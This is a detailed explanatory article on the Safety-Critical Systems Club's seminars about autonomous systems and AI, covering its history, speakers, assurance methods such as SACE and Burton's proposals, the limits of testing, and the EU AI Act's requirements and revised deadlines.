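# Safety-Critical Systems Club seminars on machine learning, autonomous systems and AI safety

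## What is the Safety-Critical Systems Club, and which events has it held on AI and autonomy?

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) is a British professional network for people who work on system safety. A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause comparable harm, such as an aircraft's flight controls or a railway's signals. The Club says in its own description, *The Safety-Critical Systems Club*, that it brings together engineers from many industries, academics, suppliers of tools and services, and safety regulators. It publishes a newsletter, supports working groups that write guidance, and holds one-day seminars throughout the year and a three-day symposium every February. Some of the seminars have covered autonomous systems since at least 2014, and most of those since 2024 have covered AI.

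Much of the members' work is assurance, which means giving justified confidence that a system is safe enough for its use. They often do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. For a level crossing, engineers might claim that the barriers always come down before a train arrives, and support the claim with a hazard analysis, test results and failure rates for the parts. Members also follow functional safety standards, the established rules for engineering safety into electronics and software. IEC 61508 is the general standard and ISO 26262 is the one for cars. On many projects, an independent safety assessor (ISA), an outside person or body, judges whether the safety work is adequate.

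### Origins and formats

In their memoir *View From The Desk* (2022), Anderson and Atkinson, who ran the Club for most of its life, trace it to worries about unreliable software in the early 1980s. Two university centres, at City in London and at Newcastle, started a Software Reliability and Metrics Club in 1984. By the end of the decade programmable electronics were spreading into every sector, and two public funders called for schemes to reduce the added risk. The centres' bid won funding that tapered off over three years, after which the Club had to support itself. Its first meeting, in Manchester in July 1991, drew 256 people, still its record when Anderson and Atkinson wrote. The University of York took over running the Club from Newcastle in August 2016.

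A seminar is usually held in central London and has a handful of talks of about 45 minutes each, followed by a general discussion. According to Anderson and Atkinson, seminars barely cover their costs, and the symposium keeps the Club solvent. The symposium has an exhibition, selects most of its papers from submitted abstracts, and publishes them in a volume. Symposium talks therefore usually have a written paper, while the only record of a seminar talk may be an abstract and some slides.

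### The events

The table below covers the Club's one-day events on autonomy and AI. Most of the dates for 2024 to 2026 come from the Club's 2024 calendar and its event lists for 2025 and 2026. The entry for the 2019 tutorial comes from the University of York's list of its researchers' engagements that year.

| Date | Event and place | Theme | Announced speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2014 | Safety of Autonomous Systems, London | Drones, driverless trains and cars | None named in the notice |
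| 17 May 2018 | Eye of the ISA on Highly Automated Vehicles, London | Independent assessment of automated transport | None named in the notice |
| 2019 | Tutorial on safety assurance of autonomy and machine learning, London | As in the title | None named in the listing |
| 20 April 2023 | Safety of Autonomy in Complex Environments, London and online | City streets, shipping lanes, ports and mines | University, research institute, car and ship industries |
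| 25 April 2024 | Frameworks for Safe AI Systems, London | Ethics, law, regulation, design goals | Law firm, consultancy, university, public bodies |
| 27 June 2024 | Developing Safe AI Systems, London | Methods, testing, quality assurance | Aircraft maker, consultancy, university |
| 26 September 2024 | Deployment, Operations and Maintenance of Safe AI Systems, London | Bringing AI into service | University, vehicle engineers, consultancies |
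| 28 November 2024 | Safe Autonomous Transport, Munich | Progress and problems on road and rail; standards | Car maker, train automation firm, university, research institute |
| 19 June 2025 | How Safety Culture has to Change with AI, London | Accountability, oversight, human skills | Consultants, rail safety body, Royal Air Force |
| 9 October 2025 | Complying with the EU AI Act, Brussels | Law, liability, standards | Universities, research institute, industry federation, consultant |
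| 25 June 2026 | How to Make the Most of AI, London | Generative AI as a tool for safety engineers | Consultants, health service |
| 29 October 2026 | AI in a Safety Workflow, London | AI tools in development and maintenance | Car supplier, certifier, software and monitoring firms, consultancy, aerospace institute |
| 12 November 2026 | Safety Assurance for AI Systems, London | Assuring AI under uncertainty | University, national AI institute, consultancies, nuclear regulator |

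The Club continued to hold seminars between the 2019 tutorial and April 2023, but its index of publications has no report on an AI seminar from that period. The index does have reports on ageing software, multicore processors and the measurement of risk. The absence is only weak evidence that no AI seminar took place, because the index also lacks a report on the April 2023 seminar, which did take place. The Club also covered autonomy outside its seminars. Its symposium volumes for 2019 and 2020 are titled *Engineering Safe Autonomy* and *Assuring Safe Autonomy*, and a working group issued four versions of its safety objectives for autonomous systems between 2019 and 2024.

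### From driverless trains to language models

Mike Parsons, who coordinated the Club's events, defined autonomous systems in the notice for the 2014 seminar as those that can operate without human intervention and perform sophisticated tasks, alone or with other systems (Parsons, 2014, *SCSC Event*). His examples were drones, driverless trains and a newer group that was reaching consumers, including cars with automatic functions. Some of these machines would eventually mix with people. He asked how people would interact with them, how anyone could be confident in their operation, how they would achieve the required level of safety, which standards apply, and who would certify or approve them.

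The notice doesn't mention machine learning, but it does mention approval and human interaction, so the later seminars on law and culture revisited these questions for a new kind of machine.

The Club announced its 2018 event as a day on the difficulties of independent safety assessment for vehicles, swarms and collaborative systems, in a notice that Ladkin (2018) forwarded to the same mailing list as *Safety-Critical Systems Club Events*. The symposium that February had already included an overview of machine learning by José Faria, and the term first appeared in the title of a one-day event with the 2019 tutorial.

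The 2023 seminar was based on the University of York's guidance on the Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments (SACE), according to the seminar notice, *The Safety-Critical Systems Club seminar*. The programme, given in the Club's *Safety of Autonomy in Complex Environments*, ranged from road vehicles and ships to heavy machinery.

Later that year, in the week of the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the Club told its members that every one-day seminar in 2024 would have an AI theme. It repeated the plan in *AI is the big theme this year*. The three London seminars followed the stages of a system's life. *Frameworks for Safe AI Systems*, in April, covered law, ethics and high-level goals; the June seminar covered building and testing; and *Deployment, Operations and Maintenance of Safe AI Systems*, in September, covered training, roll-out and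 upkeep. The Club still covered vehicles, and devoted its first seminar on the European mainland, *Safe Autonomous Transport*, to them.

In 2025 the Club turned to people and law in its two events. For *How Safety Culture has to Change With AI*, it drew up nine questions, including whether developers or operators are responsible for safety and how to treat someone who wrongly overrides the machine. It aimed the Brussels seminar at people who build or introduce AI systems in fields such as policing, healthcare and power transmission.

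In 2026 the Club's AI events covered two separate subjects. *How to Make the Most of AI* and *AI in a Safety Workflow* were about using AI as a tool for safety engineering, especially large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and generate text. In November, *Safety Assurance for AI Systems* returned to the subject of assuring AI itself. An engineer can be keen on using AI as a tool but doubtful about assuring AI systems, so enthusiasm at one kind of event is little guide to opinion at the other.

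### Who spoke

The Club's announcements name speakers for the ten events from April 2023 onwards. With each person counted once per event, and the hosts left out, there are 51 appearances by 45 people:

| Sector | Appearances |
|---|---|
| Industry and consultancy | 27 |
| Universities and research institutes | 18 |
| Regulators and public bodies | 6 |

Speakers from the University of York made nine of the 18 academic appearances. This is unsurprising given the university's ties to the Club, but it gives one school of thought a good deal of the programme. In the smallest group, only Andrew White, of the Office for Nuclear Regulation, came from a safety regulator in the strict sense. The other five came from the UK Atomic Energy Authority, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, the Rail Safety and Standards Board, the Royal Air Force and NHS England. The mix of speakers also varies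 a great deal by subject. The safety culture seminar and the June 2026 workshop had no university speakers on the programme, whereas five of the seven speakers in Brussels came from universities or a research institute.

These figures are rough because some people fit more than one category. Roger Rivett, counted here under industry, spent 37 years in car engineering and then became both a consultant and a fellow of a York programme. The Rail Safety and Standards Board belongs to the rail industry, and a stricter count would put its speaker in a different category. Announcements also vary. One version of the page for *Developing Safe AI Systems* lists two speakers, while another adds Gary Brown of Airbus, whom the count includes. The lists show which speakers the organisers could get, and the audience may have been a different mix of people.

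### Two meanings of "AI safety"

At the Club's events, "AI safety" mostly means that a particular system, in a particular use, does not hurt anyone. In government and at AI companies, the phrase often refers to the risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, including deliberate misuse and loss of human control. *AI Safety* (Habli and McDermid, 2024), an article by two York professors in the Club's May 2024 newsletter, discusses how broadly to define "safety".

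They start from the traditional concern with accidental, physical harm, which the profession had already widened to include psychological and environmental harm. Their example of AI in this traditional frame is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car's software misclassified her and misjudged her path, the human operator was not watching the road, and investigators named the operator's failure as the probable cause. Other problems fit the frame less neatly. One is security, since someone can make a car misread a stop sign by putting small stickers on it. Others are discrimination, misinformation and the working conditions of the people who label training data.

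Habli and McDermid then try out several scopes on six cases:

- An autonomous car misreads stop signs and crashes. This counts even on the traditional definition.
- A health screening system matches existing services overall but does worse for patients with dark skin. It counts once the definition takes in unequal shares of physical harm.
- A clinical decision aid weakens trust in doctors' judgement. It counts if social harms can be direct causes of injury.
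- A generative system spreads fake news that erodes confidence in independent regulators. It counts if they can also be indirect causes or context.
- A sentencing system makes racially biased recommendations, and AI-generated posts undermine confidence in an election result. These two clearly count only if ethical and political harms matter in their own right.

Habli and McDermid think the last and broadest scope might overwhelm existing safety methods. They prefer to keep physical, psychological and environmental harm as the end points and to treat everything else as a direct or indirect cause. This is workable, and it gives engineers a reason to care about misinformation. But it means a racially biased prison sentence matters only if an analyst can trace it to one of those end points, which they concede is hard. That step seems unnecessary, since an unjust prison term already looks like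 a harm.

The article goes less far on frontier AI. Habli and McDermid cite a British government paper on frontier models as one source of the pressure to widen the meaning of "safety", but none of their cases involves operators losing control of a model. The broadening they argue for began before the current models. McDermid (2022), in *Safe, Ethical & Sustainable*, urged engineers to weigh social benefits and harms, using the example of driverless cars that reduce total road deaths but leave the number of cyclists killed unchanged.

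Work since then, mostly outside the seminars, has come closer to combining the two meanings. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Mark Sujan, John McDermid and colleagues propose a safety case for AI systems of varying capability that covers privacy and equity as well as safety. The University of York presented the method as suitable for frontier AI too. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) apply the practice of fields such as aircraft flight control to AI Safety Frameworks, the policies by which developers manage severe risks from their models. Robin Bloomfield had drafted parts of the bid that founded the Club. The philosopher Laura Fearnley gave a talk on the stretching of the word itself, which York published as *Understanding concept creep in safe AI* (2025).

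### What the record holds

The surviving records of the seminars are event pages, abstracts and newsletter reports. An event page shows what the Club announced, an abstract what a speaker planned to say, and a newsletter report what a Club member wrote afterwards. These records sometimes differ. The 2025 programme lists a talk by the consultant Paul Traub on automation policy and human performance, but the newsletter report adds "in Autonomous Weapons Application" to the talk's title.

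Six of the thirteen events have a published report. Four of the reports, all in *Seminar Report*, cover 2024 events: Menon (2024) on frameworks, Daniels (2024) on development, Menon (2025) on deployment, and Hampton (2025) on Munich. Catherine Menon also reported on the safety culture day in *SCSC Seminar* (2025), and Paul Hampton reported on the Brussels event in *Seminar* (2026). The newsletter index lists no issues dated 2014 or 2018, so little can be inferred from the lack of reports on those years' seminars. Its newest entries date from May 2026, before that year's three events. Anyone can read the newsletter, but the Club reserves many slides, videos and papers for members. It has posted slides and videos with the programme for the October 2026 event.

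Hampton and Menon, who reported on the 2025 events, are both insiders. Hampton edits the newsletter and spoke at the June 2026 workshop, and Menon, a lecturer at the University of Hertfordshire, has written several symposium papers. Their accounts are friendly talk-by-talk summaries, with a page or less on the closing discussion. Menon writes that the audience were "in general agreement" on a point and Hampton that there was "consensus", but neither says how many people were in the room or how anyone measured their views. Neither account includes a delegate survey, and the event pages give no attendance figures. The only available guide is Anderson and Atkinson's average of 78 people per event up to 2016, which includes the much larger symposia, so a typical seminar probably drew fewer.

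The price narrows the audience further. In 2023 and 2024 a day cost members £245 and others £390, which included a year's membership. By June 2025 the prices were £259 and £408, and the 2026 events cost £265. *Complying with the EU AI ACT*, a notice from the Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS), lists the Brussels event at €315, or €35 for students and retired people. Most delegates paying the full rate probably had an employer willing to cover it.

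## How do the speakers propose to show that a learning or autonomous system is safe?

Engineers normally show that software is safe by writing down what it must do and then checking that it does. They break each safety requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can implement them, then test the finished parts against the requirements they came from. Engineers call this the V-model because its diagram is shaped like a V. In his abstract for a Safety-Critical Systems Club seminar in November 2026, Simon Burton of the University of York argued that machine learning undermines this method, which he said is used in ISO 26262, IEC 61508 and the aircraft software standard DO-178C. These standards are based on the assumption that engineers can design deterministic behaviour into software and check it against an explicit specification.

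Many trained networks are deterministic in the sense that they give the same answer every time they receive the same image. But nobody wrote the rule that produces the answer, so nobody can check the network against it. A slightly different image may also get a different answer.

### What a learned component lacks

Developers of a network that detects pedestrians can write "the car shall not hit pedestrians", but they can't turn that into a rule about pixels, so they train the network on examples. Burton calls the difference between the safety goal and what engineers can expect of the trained component a semantic gap. Richard Hillman of the vehicle engineering firm HORIBA MIRA made a similar point in London in September 2024, according to Menon's report in the February newsletter of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (2025). He said machine learning creates a large black box, which makes it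 much harder to pass requirements down from the vehicle to its subsystems.

Burton also worries about epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing enough rather than from chance. For example, developers may not know whether the training images included enough wheelchair users at dusk, and more data helps only if someone realises what is missing. Burton says that this uncertainty usually goes unquantified, so a safety case can look complete while nobody knows how much it leaves out.

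### Why testing can't fill the gap

A team that can't trace requirements into a network might try to test the finished system until they trust it. Suppose the system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is then e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, a team that sees no failures must test until that chance falls to 5%, which takes about 3/λ hours. For a rate of one failure per 100 million hours, that is 300 million hours. This would take about 34,000 years of continuous driving with one vehicle, or 34 years with a thousand. A single failure during the test would raise the total to about 470 million hours.

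Nick Tudor's article on drones in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's May 2025 newsletter gives the European limits for each type of catastrophic failure: 1 in 100 million flight hours for the riskiest drones below the fully certified category, and 1 in a billion for large aircraft. Aircraft makers meet such limits by combining failure rates for parts with design rules, such as the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, and a strict process for developing software, rather than by flying for billions of hours. The software process depends on written requirements, so a component that learns its behaviour from data weakens the part of the safety argument that made up for the lack of test hours.

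The calculation also assumes that the software doesn't change during the test. At the Munich seminar in November 2024, Mario Trapp of the research institute Fraunhofer IKS said that Tesla issues about 40 releases a year, or one every nine days. Collecting 300 million hours on each release before the next one would take about 1.4 million cars driving nonstop. Torben Stolte of Volkswagen also said there that proving that very rare events are rare enough would take billions of miles, which isn't practical before launch.

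Simulation is faster, but it also has too many possible cases to test. Hillman's example was the Harlander project, which used the Belfast Harbour Estate for two autonomous vehicles, timed to meet the trains. The awkward cases included confusing signs and runaway seals. Testers first describe a scenario in words, such as a van pulling out of a side road. They then choose which parameters to vary, such as speed, distance and light, and run the scenario with particular values. With 30 parameters and 20 possible values for each, one scenario produces 20³⁰, or about 10³⁹, test cases, which would take more than 10²² years to run at a billion cases a second.

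Testers therefore take a statistical sample, which may miss a dangerous combination. Hillman proposed combining several kinds of test evidence and adding analysis of the design. He said this covers only the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation. He described this as a tiny fraction of the whole safety case.

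### Burton's four remedies

Burton proposes four additions to established practice. He worked out much of the reasoning in a paper for the Club's 2026 symposium, *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*. In it, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) trace the gaps in assurance to their causes and look for ways to narrow them.

Burton begins with the safety claims, which he wants engineers to tie to a context and inform with ethics. "This shuttle is safe" is too vague to test. Engineers can instead make a claim about a particular shuttle on a particular route, stating who it might hurt and which harms matter, and then break that claim down into expectations for the learned parts. He names the York guidance, SACE, as one way of doing this.

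Next, Burton wants explicit causal models of the world. Developers already describe an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which an autonomous system is meant to work, such as dry roads, daylight and speeds below 50 km/h. Burton considers a static list too weak. Such a list might include "low sun", but a causal model would add that low sun causes glare, that glare hides pedestrians from the camera, and that wet roads make the glare worse. According to Burton and colleagues, such models allow more rigorous statements about whether a set of safety requirements is complete and consistent. This looks like a gain, though the requirements are complete only relative to the model, and if nobody thought of glare, it will be missing from both.

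The third remedy is a dialectic style of argument, in which people actively look for defeaters, or reasons to doubt a claim in the safety case, and the argument must answer them. Burton recommends it because engineers tend to collect material that supports their claims. If a team claims that its detector finds 99.9% of pedestrians, someone might object that the test images came from the same city as the training images. The team then has to run new tests or weaken the claim. The method makes bias easier to see, but it depends on critics who know the system well and are free to object.

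Finally, Burton wants assurance to continue throughout the system's life. Operators would monitor the system, track indicators of risk that change with conditions, and revise the safety case as they learn. Several speakers supported some version of this. Stolte would rely on indicators such as good design before launch and on statistics from real driving afterwards. In September 2024, Jane Fenn of York proposed a separate argument for operational safety, linked to the design argument, but warned that it isn't always clear what to monitor in an AI system.

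Trapp went further than either of them and suggested filling gaps in the evidence with small pieces gathered in the field, which he called micro-evidence. He also suggested that a system should assess risk while it runs. Traditional analysis assumes the worst outcome of each hazard, whereas a vehicle that could assess its current situation might safely do more on an empty road than on a crowded one. However, field evidence is collected after the public has been exposed to the risk, and the software that assesses the situation needs its own safety argument.

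Mathias Verbeke of KU Leuven was less confident that these remedies are ready. According to Hampton's report for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, he told the Brussels seminar in October 2025 that AI becomes harder to assure as it becomes more capable, just when assurance matters more. He said engineers need better ways to specify a system's purpose and risks, to measure the uncertainty of a model's output, and to monitor a model as its performance degrades. Models degrade partly because of data drift, in which the inputs they receive in use move away from those they were trained on. Verbeke and his colleagues are still researching all three methods, and Burton's programme needs them all. Without a good measure of uncertainty, for example, a vehicle's model may assign high confidence to a wrong output just when its monitor should step in.

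Burton doesn't promise proof either. In Munich he asked whether anyone can make definitive statements about the safety of AI, and answered "it depends!" He said safety becomes harder to argue as the system and its surroundings become more complex. He and his co-authors accept that some uncertainty will always remain, and want the safety case to make clear how strong its claims are. Admitting that a case is weak is better than false confidence, but someone still has to decide whether to let the system operate.

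### SACE, stage by stage

SACE is the most detailed method that the Club's speakers have presented. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, divide the work into eight stages, which run alongside a company's existing safety process. At the end of each stage the team fills in an argument pattern, a reusable template of claims with places for the evidence. One of their examples is a robot that delivers packages around an office, and it serves to illustrate the stages:

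1. **Operating context.** The team states what the robot does by itself and where. The example robot can't load its own packages, so a person must. The description of the building has to be detailed enough to matter: "wall" won't do, because a laser sensor can miss a translucent one. The team then lists the scenarios that the robot may meet.
2. **Hazardous scenarios.** At each decision point, the team compares what is really there, what the robot believes is there, and what it could do. If there is an object in its path and the robot is unaware of it, carrying on means a collision. Stopping isn't automatically safe, since a halted robot may cause an obstruction.
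3. **Safe operating concept.** The team defines "sufficiently safe" and writes requirements for the whole robot, such as sounding a warning when it is moving and a person is present. It may also define narrower operating domains and say when they apply.
4. **Safety requirements.** Engineers divide these requirements among the subsystems and show that each keeps its original intent.
5. **Design.** They justify the design decisions at each level and show that the design can meet the requirements.
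6. **Hazardous failures.** They look for new dangers that the chosen design may have introduced, and change the design or add requirements.
7. **Operation out of context.** They show that the robot can recognise the edge of its domain, cross it safely in either direction, and keep risk to a minimum outside it.
8. **Verification.** They choose and justify methods of checking, then gather evidence that the robot meets its requirements. This is the stage that changed most in the July 2026 version.

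At any stage, the team may discover something that requires it to return to an earlier one. The work on hazardous scenarios is probably the most distinctive part, because it makes engineers consider errors in how a robot interprets its situation as well as faults in its parts. It still depends on people thinking of the scenarios, and Hawkins and colleagues say that nobody can list them all for somewhere as open as a city street. They ask teams to leave as few scenarios unidentified as possible, though nobody can know how many remain.

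SACE does not cover components built with machine learning, which have separate York guidance called AMLAS. It also leaves out fleets of collaborating machines, and legal and ethical questions. It covers only the work before a system enters service, so it excludes most of Burton's fourth remedy. Hawkins was due to speak on that subject in June 2024, under the provisional title "Through-life assurance of ML systems".

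Stolte's experience at Volkswagen raises a doubt about the templates. He found general argument patterns hard to define because safety cases cover such diverse topics, and he said that an argument has to fit the organisation that makes it. The York authors expect users to adapt the patterns and add detail, so they would accept part of this. But a template can make a thin argument look finished, so an assessor would need to examine closely what a team has put into it.

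The UK Atomic Energy Authority tried SACE while developing a robotic glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material, in which AI would help prepare and process the contents. In *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (2024), Mulvana, Marsland and Boden report that they used SACE to "generate confidence in our initial AI glovebox design". They offered the safety case to a scheme in which the Office for Nuclear Regulation explores new technology with developers. Phill Mulvana also spoke about SACE in a nuclear context at the Club's April 2024 seminar.

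This is useful evidence that a team in a demanding industry can put the method into practice, but weaker evidence that the method works well. The glovebox was at an early stage of design, so there was no operating record to compare with the safety case. The symposium listing also names Richard Hawkins and Matt Osborne, who co-wrote SACE, among the paper's six authors. A better test would be for an unconnected team to use SACE and another method on the same machine and compare which hazards each missed. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Showcasing Safe AI in Nuclear Decommissioning* (2025) describes York's later work on a robotic arm for decommissioning, which York showed to regulators and industry.

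### The working group's objectives

The Club's Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (2022) took a looser approach, publishing objectives for teams to meet and leaving them to choose how. It sorted the objectives into three levels. The lowest is computation, where engineers try to prevent faults in the learned algorithm and the software and hardware that run it. The next is architecture, where they try to make the system tolerate faults that occur anyway. The highest is the platform, such as a whole car, where they decide what the machine should and shouldn't do. In a self-driving car, route planning belongs to the computation level, and a sanity check on the planned route belongs to the architecture level.

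One objective for the architecture is that "operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated." This partly gets round the semantic gap. If a simpler, well-understood check can catch a dangerous output, engineers no longer have to show that the network is right every time. Such a check works best where dangerous outputs are easy to recognise. A program can check that a planned route stays on the road, but it can't easily check whether a network has overlooked a pedestrian unless it has another way of finding pedestrians.

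Teams had applied the objectives to a number of projects, but the working group acknowledged that the justification for them was still stronger in theory than in practice, and didn't consider them "proven through use". It also kept words such as "appropriate" and "suitable" in the objectives and expected users to justify how they interpreted them. This makes the objectives usable in many industries, but two teams could meet the same objective to very different standards. York's SACE is reasonably compatible with the objectives and recommends that its readers know the Club's document too.

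### Aircraft and independent assessors

Much less is on record about aircraft. Gary Brown of Airbus was due to speak in June 2024 on "Certification Use Reliance (CURe)". The rest of the title refers to bringing machine learning under Part 21, the rules by which aviation authorities approve aircraft designs, while considering the whole aircraft. The Club's announcement gives only the title, not what Brown proposed. Sixteen months later, in the closing discussion in Brussels, someone observed that aviation still had no recognised way to certify AI for safety-critical use.

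Two other Airbus speakers, Levi Lúcio and Christoph Neuböck, described a project in Munich where more than 300 people were working on a large autonomous aircraft. They kept its requirements and design in linked computer models, covering everything from the whole aircraft down to single pieces of equipment. Staff were reluctant to give up documents. Commercial tools fell short, so the team wrote some of its own. Such models help engineers trace requirements through a huge design, but they don't show whether a learned component meets its requirements.

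An independent assessor then has to judge the result. The Club's 2018 seminar on automated vehicles was about this task, but Parsons (2018), in *SCSC Update*, gives only the seminar's aims. SACE, which was written for assessors as well as developers, is meant to show assessors what to examine.

Speaking in Munich, Henrik Putzer of the firm Cognitron was more confident in existing methods. He thought the traditional risk-based approach would still work with some changes, mainly a proper account of how AI fails. He described a German standard that fits neural networks into a V-model. Developers prepare the training data on the way down, and on the way up they verify the training, the design, the function and the meaning of what the network has learned. He said the assessors' visit should go reasonably well if a team follows the standard. It probably would, because assessors can check whether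 a team followed a process, but following it doesn't establish how often the network will fail on a real road.

Like Putzer, Burton wants to add his remedies to existing practice incrementally, with more rigour for more complex and critical systems, although he speaks of a paradigm shift. None of the speakers proposed abandoning the safety case or thought that testing alone would be enough.

### How safe is safe enough?

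All these methods require someone to say how much risk is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues assume an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists and leave the research on it to others. One of the working group's objectives is that a team should define acceptably safe behaviour. Volkswagen uses the ISO 26262 definition of safety, "the absence of unreasonable risk", and Stolte asked what makes a risk unreasonable. A count of deaths and injuries can hide a greater danger to cyclists, and a comparison with human drivers depends on whether the driver is young, elderly or drunk.

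Stolte concluded that the wording of the top claim doesn't matter much, whereas Burton puts well-framed claims first. Burton seems to be right. If the top claim covers only total casualties, a team can fully satisfy it while cyclists become less safe, and nothing lower in the argument will require anyone to notice.

Alex Haag of Futurail, a start-up that automates regional trains, was the only speaker in Munich reported to have suggested a number for acceptable performance. The European rail standard EN 50126 offers three ways to justify a level of risk: estimate it directly, follow accepted practice, or compare the system with an existing one. Haag said that there was no data for a direct estimate and no accepted practice for detecting obstacles from a train. That left comparing the system with a human driver, but accident records don't include accidents that drivers avoided. Using records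 from south-west France and some assumptions, his team estimated that drivers avoid about 30% of collisions in the hardest conditions, typically at night or on curves. He suggested that a detection rate of perhaps 90% might therefore be acceptable for the AI.

The two figures measure different things. A train may detect an obstacle and still be unable to stop in time, especially on a curve, so a 90% detection rate could prevent far fewer than 90% of collisions. More broadly, Hawkins and colleagues point out that people may tolerate less or more risk from an autonomous system than from an equivalent conventional one, so a direct comparison may not be a reliable guide. Haag called the estimate work in progress, and his team was collecting more data from a train in Belgium that had already recorded 30,000 km.

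## What do law, standards and regulators ask for?

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 to regulate AI systems according to the harm they could do. At the Club's Brussels seminar in October 2025, Jan De Bruyne, a professor of IT law at KU Leuven, explained the Act. Jelle Hoedemaekers, of the Belgian technology federation Agoria, explained the standards meant to help companies comply with it. Hampton summarised both talks in the Club's newsletter. The EU amended the Act nine months after the seminar, so some of what the speakers said is now out of date.

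### How the AI Act sorts systems

De Bruyne described the Act's four levels of risk. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems are legal but must meet strict requirements. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to transparency rules, and most other systems face little regulation. General-purpose models, such as large language models, have separate rules. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, lists nine banned practices, one more than at the time of the seminar. The newest ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

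The Act can class a system as high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The product route covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, if EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. The list of high-risk uses includes scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who gets a loan. None of these uses can injure anyone directly, so the Act comes close to the broadest meaning of "safety" that Habli and McDermid considered.

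The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), rewrote the EU's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only assists the user or improves performance has no safety function. In a surgical robot, software that stops the arm near an artery qualifies. Software that smooths the surgeon's movements would also qualify if a fault could injure the patient, even though it might look like user assistance. Engineers therefore need a hazard analysis before they can classify the system.

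The Act does not directly cover much of the Club's traditional work. Its first annex lists product laws in two sections. For products in Section A, such as medical devices and lifts, the Act's high-risk rules apply alongside the product law. Section B includes aircraft, road vehicles, railways and marine equipment. Most of the Act does not apply directly to these, and EU lawmakers are supposed to write matching requirements into each sector's own rules. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council moved machinery from Section A to Section B to avoid overlaps between the Act and the machinery rules. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

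### From requirements to standards

For high-risk systems, De Bruyne listed requirements for risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency and human oversight. Providers also need a quality management system and a plan for monitoring the system after it goes on sale. A team that already keeps a safety case will have done some of this work, and the Act lets companies add AI-specific risks to their existing processes. But the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, with no set failure rate, and it doesn't require a safety case. The Club's working group also left its users to interpret words like "appropriate".

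Standards are meant to supply the detail. Hoedemaekers called them the "unsung heroes" of technological life and gave the example of shipping containers, whose standard dimensions transformed world trade. In EU product regulation, legislators have long set the broad requirements and left standards bodies to work out the technical specifications. The Commission described the steps in its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry. It asks a recognised body, such as CEN or CENELEC, to write a standard, reviews the result, and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if the review is positive. The text is then a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities start by assuming that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. A company may comply in some other way, but it must then show that its system meets those requirements.

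Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid assessment by an outside body if it follows harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council confirmed in 2026 that this option remains open when the product contains high-risk AI. For some products, then, there would be no independent assessor to catch what a weak standard missed.

Hoedemaekers listed several problems with applying this system to AI. The EU designed it for physical products, but AI is digital and its makers can change it after sale. Access to standards is also disputed. He cited the Malamud case, in which the EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public interest justified releasing certain harmonised standards. European standards contain more mandatory requirements than international ones, so a firm that follows an international standard may still fall short. Companies were also unsure which standards they needed, and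 the August 2026 deadline was only ten months away.

He also mentioned criticism that the process is not transparent. The European Ombudsman also asked the Commission how open and inclusive the drafting of AI standards was. Hoedemaekers wanted more experts to join the committees instead of criticising "from the sidelines". His view is fair to the volunteers who do the drafting, but committee work takes staff time, which large companies can spare more easily than small ones.

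Even finished standards may not tell engineers how to comply. Mathias Verbeke said that the European committee's standards cover the Act's requirements well but lack technical depth. He said they explain what is needed and why, but are vague about how to do it.

### The deadlines moved

De Bruyne gave the dates correctly as the law then stood. The two dates for high-risk systems no longer hold:

| Rules | Start date given in Brussels | Start date in December 2026 |
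|---|---|---|
| General date for the Act | August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk because of use | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because of product | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk deadline. The European Parliament and Council gave the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for the delay. Hoedemaekers was right to worry about the timetable. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025.

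CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard written to support the Act, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, dates the standard's citation in the Official Journal to 14 October 2026, just over a year after the Brussels seminar. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links it to Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management. The standard concerns how a company organises its work, so it doesn't set how accurate or robust a system has to be. The other standards were still in development in October.

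The amendment also clarified which systems are exempt from the new rules. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the rules, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. Manufacturers of other systems have an incentive to avoid significant design changes, even though Burton and others want operators to keep learning from a system in service and acting on what they learn.

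### Who answers for the harm?

A company can comply with the Act and still have to pay when its system hurts someone. De Bruyne distinguished contractual liability, which a supplier owes to its customer, from extra-contractual liability, which it might owe to a stranger such as a pedestrian. He said the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and the test is whether it is as safe as people can legitimately expect.

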